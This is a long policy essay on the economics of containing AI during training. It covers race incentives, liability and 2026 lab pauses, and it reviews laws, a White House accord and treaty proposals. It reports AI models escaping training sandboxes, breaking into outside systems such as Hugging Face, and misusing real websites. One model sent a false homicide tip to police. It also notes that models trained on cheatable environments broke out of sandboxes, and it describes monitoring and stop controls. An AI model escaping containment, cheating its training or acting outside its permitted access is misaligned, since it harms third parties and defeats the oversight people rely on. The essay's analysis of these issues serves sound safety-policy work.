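An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a container would cost a firm $10 billion in lost profits and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and destroy the firm, which is worth $200 billion. The container saves the world $100 billion on average, but it saves the firm only $2 billion. A firm that considers only its own money will skip the container, even if it has no competitors.

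Competition can make even the firm's own share of the loss irrelevant to when it moves. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even though they expect to lose by racing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the leader and the follower suffer the same expected loss from a disaster. Suppose that loss is D, and that without it going first would be worth A and going second B. The advantage of going first is then (A − D) − (B − D) = A − B, whatever the size of D. If A is 10, B is 4 and D is 12, a firm expects to lose 2 by going first and 8 by going second, so it hurries to go first.

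This holds only if D is the same in both cases. A firm whose container made a disaster less likely would reduce D by going first and using it, and in the 2013 model the size of the loss affects how much safety each team chooses. Tan's result applies best to a firm that thinks its actions won't affect whether the disaster happens, which any firm in a race has a motive to believe.

Even if firms cooperated perfectly, they would still not bear the harm that a disaster does to others. Suppose that, in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and pacing raises them by 5%. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research, pacing together is more profitable than racing together only when that risk is above about 5%. At 4% a year, the firms would agree to race, with about a one-in-three chance of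 disaster within ten years. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took society's losses into account.

Customers could reward safety, but mostly the kind that protects them. A company that buys an AI service can notice whether the service leaks documents or breaks software. It can't easily see how the developer contained the model during training, and it gets only a tiny share of the benefit if better containment prevents a worldwide disaster. So if two products are equally useful, the company has little reason to pay much more for the one whose developer used better containment.

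An insurer has a stronger reason to inspect the container, because it pays for accidents. A lower premium for ordinary accidents could make a medium container worth its price. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, even in the largest disasters. If it has $50 billion, a container that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point saves it $0.5 billion on average, so it has no reason to offer a discount close to the container's $10 billion cost. Courts likewise can't collect more from a liable developer than the company is worth. Tan still expects well-designed liability to deter dangerous deployment, because smaller accidents and catastrophes would come from the same alignment failures. A developer that fixed those failures to avoid ordinary lawsuits would also make a catastrophe less likely.

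### Volkswagen and Boeing

Reckless companies can be competent enough to win, though some people hope otherwise. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples of companies that stayed among the largest in their industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight-control system and played them down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The page attributes both cases to pressure to bring high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors.

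Volkswagen's extra pollution is a clear example of an externality. It harmed people who breathed the air, while the buyer got a car that performed well. The market therefore gave the company little reason to be honest, and the cheating continued for seven years. In Boeing's case, the people killed were its customers' passengers, so airlines had strong reason to care about the flaw, but they couldn't respond because they didn't know about it.

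Both companies later paid massive settlements, and their brands suffered. Their survival shows only that cutting corners didn't destroy them, not that it was profitable overall. Two famous examples also can't show how often cutting corners is profitable, since companies ruined by carelessness are no longer around to be counted. They do show that a company can be both reckless and competent. They also show that punishment tends to come years after the advantage, so it is little help against an accident that leaves nobody alive to impose it.

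### Why owners might release a contained system

Competition continues after a team has contained its AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI under external constraints is less useful to its owners than one that acts freely, so not every owner will keep the constraints. Their survey gives several reasons why even an oracle may not remain one for long.

The most direct reason is speed. Trading programs make decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, so a firm that insisted on approval would lose to one that didn't. Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the American military's plan to move from robot weapons that need a human order to weapons that a human merely supervises. In some missile-defence systems, the operator has only seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the same pressure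 in any field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly.

The prospect of losing money may not make an owner cautious. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million, and other firms kept trusting trading programs with their money. Caution should be easier to maintain in automated trading than in many other fields, because each firm bears its own losses.

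Some reasons have nothing to do with profit. A dying person, or the losing side in a war, might release a dangerous system because even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Some designers might think an advanced mind deserves freedom. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) also lists criminals and terrorists among those who might release such a system. It describes a scenario in which owners put an AGI in charge of a major corporation and let it use the company's resources as it likes.

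Owners can also give up control without releasing the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, following its recommendations automatically may become normal, and doing otherwise may become hard to justify. An official who follows a machine's advice exactly can also shift the blame if it goes wrong. A busy company could treat its oracle the same way, and the oracle's short answers would then determine the company's decisions even though the container was intact.

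One team's container doesn't restrain another team's AI. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that a cautious group's success may do little good if a different group later builds an AI and deliberately releases it. If each of the 72 programmes in the 2020 survey eventually had a dangerous system and an independent 1% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 52%. Most of those programmes will never build such a system, but even with only ten capable teams, a 5% chance for each would make the overall chance 40%.

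## What AI developers have adopted so far

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that developers will not contain a powerful AI, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sceptics once told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system much freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI safe but useless. Developers want it to cure diseases and invent things, and they earn more from an assistant that can read email and browse the web. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company did constrain its AI, an AI built by somebody more reckless would control the future.

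This prediction goes further than the 2016 survey, which expressed doubt only that competitive projects would accept very burdensome measures. If developers adopted moderate containment, that would disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction but not contradict the survey.

Much of what AI companies do supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Companies let their models run code and connect their products to the internet, and Microsoft and Apple promote assistants that can see a user's email, photos and calendar. Yudkowsky and Soares say the one exception is that models don't have internet access during training, although the computers they train on do. Outsiders could not easily check this. In March 2025, a LessWrong user asked whether companies connect models to the live internet during training or use offline copies of websites, in a post titled *How much do frontier LLMs code and browse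 while in training*. OpenAI later announced that it had removed live access from its most advanced models during training, so at least some of them must have had it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is similar to the 2013 race model, in which a leading team that minds losing does best to take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

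OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a comparable exception. Under the framework, a system with a High level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The exception makes sense if OpenAI's restraint protects people less once they face the same danger from another developer's system.

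Both exceptions depend on the company's own judgment of its rivals. If two developers each believed the other was ahead or less careful, both could relax their safeguards without breaking their own rules. Such beliefs can be wrong, as in the late 1950s, when many Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in the missile race although the United States was ahead.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from "pacing" across the whole field, which Anthropic says requires coordination between government and industry. Anthropic supports a lawful and verifiable mechanism for such pacing and doesn't regard its own restraint as a substitute for an agreement. Even so, both companies stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for such a mechanism.

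### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic began strengthening its security in April, months before it discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were running more autonomous agents than its access controls could handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

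Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and each environment consists of a task, its tools and a way of grading the result. Engineers found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including opportunities to cheat. The freeze was meant to repair the training, but it is also relevant to containment because a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 environments that allowed cheating tended to break out of its sandbox in later simulations.

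Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that its models had reached the real internet. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

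Another reason, besides the break-in, was that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework already required safeguards during development at that level, so the company was partly following a rule it had published a year earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

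The stricter rules delayed researchers. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their workloads until those workloads met the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. In early September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing or slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

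### Training on a stored copy of the web

By September OpenAI was training its frontier models in what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of the web where they can learn to browse, search and use applications. On 20 September a model got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October. It explained the new arrangement on 23 October, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

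The models still have browsers, coding tools and other software, but these run in an environment disconnected from the live internet. The models may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI has reserved what it calls substantial compute for red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is secure enough to proceed. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that every frontier run now requires a simulated attack beforehand.

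Disabling live internet access during training is weaker than an air gap, because OpenAI's researchers still control the experiments remotely. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation not feasible for now, since some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and most evaluation. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company concedes access is useful for teaching models to browse. OpenAI plans to keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it didn't explain what those safeguards would be. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reconnected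 its models because its safeguards had improved or because a rival was catching up.

Faster intervention might be one such improvement. In September, according to Clubic, the escaped model carried on for almost two and a half hours after OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. People still have to give the order. The August rules allowed them up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false before they had to pause the activity, so most of the delay could come from human judgement.

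Anthropic restricted evaluations instead. On 9 October, after finding more cases in which its models had misused real websites, it extended an earlier cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations. It also ended some public evaluations or moved them offline. The limits will stay until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic, like OpenAI, will make that judgment itself.

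OpenAI's rule was still in force in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that network barriers cut entire clusters off from the internet, and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. OpenAI relies on containment most during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. The model then gets broader access to the internet and internal systems while employees use it for practical work, and eventually customers use it too. Babcock and colleagues also wanted containment mainly for the testing stage.

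Yudkowsky and Soares were therefore right about finished products, which companies still connect to almost everything, but too pessimistic about training, at least at OpenAI. Their argument that a fully contained AI is useless applies less to a model in training, because its developer doesn't yet need it to serve customers.

### What the companies have disclosed about cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount. The table lists the figures the two companies have disclosed.

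| Company | Measure | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Pause in frontier training, September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models that use tools | About 20% of the inference compute being monitored |
| OpenAI | Red-teaming of its research systems | Hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Anthropic | Staff moved to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 product engineers |
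| Anthropic | Freeze on changes to training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic | Pause in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

These figures can't be added up. The freeze at Anthropic was mainly for quality control, and OpenAI would have needed some of its monitoring even if its models had been offline, because they used tools. OpenAI has not said how much compute it reserved for further red-teaming, and Anthropic did not say in its August post what moving the engineers cost or whether it delayed a model. OpenAI acknowledged in its November post that the requirements slow its releases but did not say by how much.

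OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress, they would have used up roughly a fifth of a four-month lead. Smaller training runs continued in August, so the loss may have been less. But the largest run was on hold for longer than the two weeks, and many workloads had to wait until engineers had moved them to secure environments.

Monitoring takes computing power for as long as it runs. If it adds 20% to the computing a task needs and the supply of chips is fixed, monitored work runs about 17% slower. At that speed, a developer with a four-month lead could work for two years before a rival at full speed caught up. The real effect should be smaller because the 20% applies only to monitored inference, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls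 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the company will have to absorb it.

The red-teaming seems affordable for a large company. At an assumed price of $10 per million, 300 billion tokens would sell for $3 million, a tiny fraction of Nevo's estimate for Level 5 facilities.

The least certain drawback is what a model fails to learn. OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers a search that uses only stored pages, and its help page, *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, recommends this for research that doesn't depend on the latest information. A request for a particular address may fail if the page isn't stored. A model in training would face similar limits, and it can't learn from a copied shop how a real one handles a rejected payment unless somebody has simulated that too. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that nobody yet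 knows how well this kind of training works compared with training on the open internet.

Early evidence suggests that OpenAI has remained competitive. On 19 November, seven weeks after training resumed, the newsletter *AI #195* reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and was three points behind on another. Early comments from users were unpromising. OpenAI may have done much of the work on this model before going offline, so later models will give a better idea of how going offline affected its competitiveness.

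### Adler's case against a full air gap

After each escape, people asked why OpenAI didn't disconnect its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, answered in Fortune in October 2026, according to UNN. He explained that researchers work over a network from their offices, so if a data centre had no outside connection, they would practically have to move into it, whether it was in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler considered this an enormous burden and doubted that the security benefit would justify it if only one company disconnected its models.

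An anonymous OpenAI security engineer described the same difficulty. Training runs need many tools and other resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. A sealed building would therefore have to house more than the few people who maintain the machines. The draft Level 5 ban on interactive coding would also disrupt this work.

Adler doubts the benefit of a full air gap for two reasons. It would add protection only against escapes that the offline arrangement doesn't already prevent, such as one through the connection researchers use to control their experiments. And OpenAI's red-teaming agents found serious flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This suggests the extra benefit is modest today, though a more capable model might find a route that these agents missed.

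A developer that acts alone also reduces the total risk only slightly. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape is then about 9.6% a year. If one developer halves its own risk with an air gap, the total falls to 8.7%. If all five do so, it falls to 4.9%. The first developer would pay the whole cost of its air gap and lose ground to its rivals, while most of the danger remained.

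The argument is weaker against temporary isolation. A company might send a small team into a sealed building for a month to test one especially dangerous model while everyone else kept working remotely. The overhead would then depend on how much of the research had to happen inside.

### How heavy is offline training?

By the 2016 survey's definitions, offline training is medium containment. It is too burdensome to count as light containment, since OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems, prepare a substitute for the web and accept slower releases. But it falls short of heavy containment because the models still learn to browse and write programs, and researchers can still work from their offices. OpenAI has disclosed nothing to suggest that costs have risen by close to the 2017 guidelines' limit of an order of magnitude.

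The guidelines' other test, reliability, gives the same result, because OpenAI doesn't claim its containment would hold a superintelligence. TechCentral.ie reports that the company expects that future models may find weaknesses nobody has noticed.

Offline training could become less of a burden, because much of the engineering is a one-time expense and OpenAI can reuse its stored web for later models. Stored pages also stay the same from one run to the next. This makes experiments easier to repeat, which is one of the six requirements from 2016. The burden might grow again if customers wanted skills that agents could learn only on live websites.

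Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described using any of the heavy schemes on its frontier models. Both still let researchers read long outputs, and neither reports training under encryption or in a sealed Level 5 facility. This is consistent with the 2016 prediction about heavy containment, but the evidence covers only one year, in which two companies adopted something lighter.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also too small a sample to show what other developers do. Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers may be doing more or less than either. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined those of OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for slower development, but this doesn't show how their own companies isolate models in training. According to Engadget, some of the year's reports of AI misbehaviour involved Google, so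 it has had similar reasons to review its containers. Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of Cold War tactics, but that isn't evidence of what precautions Chinese laboratories take.

### Why these measures, and why in 2026?

The incidents best explain when the companies acted. OpenAI tightened its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in and again after 20 September, and Anthropic widened its restrictions as it found more cases. Both companies cite the incidents as a reason. Anthropic's effort in April is an exception, because the company did not yet know of any break-in and was responding to what its new model might do and to the growing number of agents.

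Public pressure came too late to explain the first measures. OpenAI announced its pause and new network controls in August, before the ten days in early September that Cyprus Mail describes, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and company leaders called for a slowdown. Pressure may have mattered more later. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The White House also directed AI companies to secure their systems, but President Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax, so not all political pressure favored caution.

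Liability is a plausible motive, but neither company has cited it. A break-in has identifiable victims who can sue, and experts were already talking of negligence. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of the sandboxes extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, considers the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence. After such criticism, a second break-in through a similar gap would be harder to defend in court.

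The companies also had a commercial reason to stop models from cheating. A model that finds the answers online gets a high score without learning the skill, and its developer may overestimate what it can do. Better isolation improves both training and evaluation, so part of the expense would have been worthwhile even if the models posed no danger to outsiders.

None of these reasons explains why the companies chose offline training over stronger containment. An air gap, or limiting the model's answers to a few bits, would have addressed the same incidents and public criticism. The obvious difference is that OpenAI could go offline and still release a competitive model within weeks, whereas heavyweight containment would have stopped most of its research.

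OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses also came within months of each other, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. Neither company says it coordinated with the other. Offline training will be harder to sustain if a rival trains agents on the live web and customers notice that those agents work better.

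## Rules and agreements that remove the competitive penalty

If every developer had to train offline, OpenAI would not have to worry about losing customers to a rival that trains on the live web. A measure required of all developers does not make any of them fall behind the others, although it still costs them money and slows them all down.

Suppose a leader is four months of progress ahead, and a rule forces it and its rival to use a container that makes their work three times slower. The leader keeps the same lead in progress, but the rival needs a year, instead of four months, to reach where the leader is today. A leader may therefore like such a rule for purely commercial reasons, and lawmakers should be wary if it offers to draft one. The leader loses this protection if the rule exempts the rival.

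Whether a rule removes the competitive penalty therefore depends heavily on whom it covers and whether anyone can check compliance. For containment, it also matters whether the rule applies during training and testing, since many product rules apply only once a product goes on sale.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union and three American states have laws governing the most capable AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the state laws. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes the European duties in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

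| Law | Start | Reporting of serious incidents | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement from August 2026 | Required | Outside experts must test very capable models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | A state office reviews safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other states | Independent audits of compliance |

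These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, describe their safeguards and report accidents. They leave the choice of container to the developer.

The EU's AI Office can now enforce its rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. But lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, and the models that broke into other companies' systems were still in testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes unnamed people who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that view prevailed, developers would be legally required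 to consider escapes before running a dangerous test.

The same people expected the European Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission had only requested information.

Checking compliance has already proved difficult. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters in November that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so a duty to report works only if the container keeps trustworthy logs.

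New York's law comes closest to regulating what happens inside a laboratory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that these companies must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

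Under New York's AI safety law, one catastrophic risk is that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), loss of control must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that damaged only computers would not have to be reported on that ground. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents each company from learning whether its rivals are careful.

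The fines are small. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with yearly sales of $20 billion takes in $3 million every 80 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million in this example. But with a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $150 million, so a $500 million container would still cost more than breaking the law. New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, which could raise the chance of getting caught.

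A developer cannot avoid New York's law by moving its headquarters, because the law applies to any covered model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. It does not cover developers with no connection to New York or models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build more capable models below that threshold.

### Liability and insurance

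Liability law can apply without a regulator, and it covers harm caused during training as well as harm caused by finished products. If a model escapes and damages a company's computers, the company can sue the developer, and a court can order the developer to hand over its logs and internal messages. But someone must first notice the escape and trace it to the developer.

Under the law of negligence, a developer is liable if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. To judge this, courts look at what others in the industry do. Once OpenAI trains offline, a rival whose model escapes from training on the live web will have more trouble defending itself. One company's precaution can therefore raise the legal risk for competitors that don't copy it, which offsets some of the competitive penalty for being careful.

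A court can hold a company liable for omitting a precaution even if nobody else in its industry takes it. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather report. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device. A court could reason the same way about a cheap, well-tested container, but hardly about encrypted training.

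Governments could also require insurance, so that a careless developer could not save money by going without it. A stronger version would make all developers share the cost of any large accident, as American nuclear power operators do. If five developers had to split a $50 billion bill equally after an escape, each would owe $10 billion even if its own container had held, so each would have a reason to inspect its rivals' containers. The largest disasters would still be mostly uninsured.

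### A voluntary accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, addresses containment more directly than the state laws do. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control:

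1. technical controls on the models;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also "aim" to hold their board committee meetings by then.

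The accord creates no legal duty and no fines, though Trump called it morally binding. It also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company chooses its own auditor. Two companies could pass their audits with very different containers, and neither would learn much from the other's success. The signatories seem aware of the problem. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that at the December meeting they stressed the need for auditing standards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

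Developers could go further by agreeing among themselves to slow down, as Amodei urges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Without a government's approval, such an agreement might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting output or development. An agreement on a minimum container should be easier to defend, because the companies could still compete on everything else. But a voluntary agreement leaves out anyone who doesn't want to join, including the developers most likely to cut corners, and the White House accord has no Chinese signatories.

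### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that societies should be "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to restrain AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it. Within one country, he favours making each dangerous step illegal until a neutral third party has certified the developer's safety case. He compares this with commercial flight and nuclear power, where companies must show that their products are safe before using them. Such a regulator could require containment during training and adjust its required strength for each new model.

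He is less confident about agreements between countries, but he thinks people exaggerate how hopeless the incentives are. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because it lowers the risk and you prefer a world that you lead. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. If you value extinction at 0, a world led by you at 1 and a world of shared influence at 0.7, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so holding back is better.

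Racing and restraint are both stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate risk, so declaring that the other side will never cooperate can make that true. Carlsmith adds that a government would rush anyway if it didn't believe in the danger.

### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a much more drastic measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

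1. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
2. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory.
3. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors have continuing physical access to the monitored chips.
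4. The coalition restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Inspectors interview researchers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.
5. Against violators, the coalition starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project directly.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the computation at which New York's law starts to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have made it illegal. The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds fairly well. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban threshold.

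Restricting chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. They therefore consider the research restrictions necessary, although they dislike them. They also admit that governments lack the political will for the agreement so far, and suggest building up to it in stages. A more modest deal may come first. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that Brussels was hoping for global rules after the American midterm elections.

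### Stopping and containing are different rules

A halt prevents anyone from creating a dangerous system, whereas a containment requirement lets developers create one as long as they keep it in an approved container.

| | Halt | Requirement to contain |
|---|---|---|
| What developers may do | Use existing models and train small ones | Train powerful models inside the container |
| What inspectors check | Where the chips are and what they run | The same, plus networks, logs, hardware, staff and outputs |
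| What a violator still has to do | Train a dangerous system | Possibly only open the container |

Scher and colleagues want to stop early because, once a dangerous system exists, inspectors have to control every computer that could run it as well as those that could train another.

While it lasts, a containment requirement gives people more of AI's benefits than a halt would, but how much more depends on the containment method required. Requiring training under today's encryption would be a halt in practice, because a three-month run would take thousands of years. Requiring offline training would let most research continue, and market competition would determine who came first, much as it does now.

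Inspecting a container also exposes secrets. A country that wants approval for its next model may have to show an international body how the model works, and Carlsmith expects governments to fear that staff from rival countries would pass this on. Any secret project could then use the leaked methods, which would shorten the delay gained through restraint. A national regulator has less of this problem because it can be neutral between companies. Counting chips reveals less than reviewing a safety case, so secrecy is a reason to prefer a halt, at least until somebody wants to resume development.

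### Developers outside the agreement and open models

Rules help only until a developer outside them catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If America and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Carlsmith calculates how quickly a hidden project could do the same through better methods, using an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. A project with 10% of the leader's computing power needs log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, and one with 1% needs about four and a half years. These periods would be longer if the agreement slowed research everywhere, and shorter if AI sped it up. Carlsmith concludes that an agreement about chips could hold for at least a few years, but doubts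 that it could last for decades.

Cheating has defeated such agreements before. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty that banned such programmes but had no effective means of verification. AI chips are easier to find than laboratories, but smuggling is a concern. Folha de Pernambuco reported in December that Nvidia's chief executive had admitted to the US Senate that some of the company's chips had been smuggled. To deter open defection, Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres where other countries could destroy them if the host expelled the inspectors. This makes cheating less attractive but also makes an attack easier, and he acknowledges that enforcement could itself lead to war.

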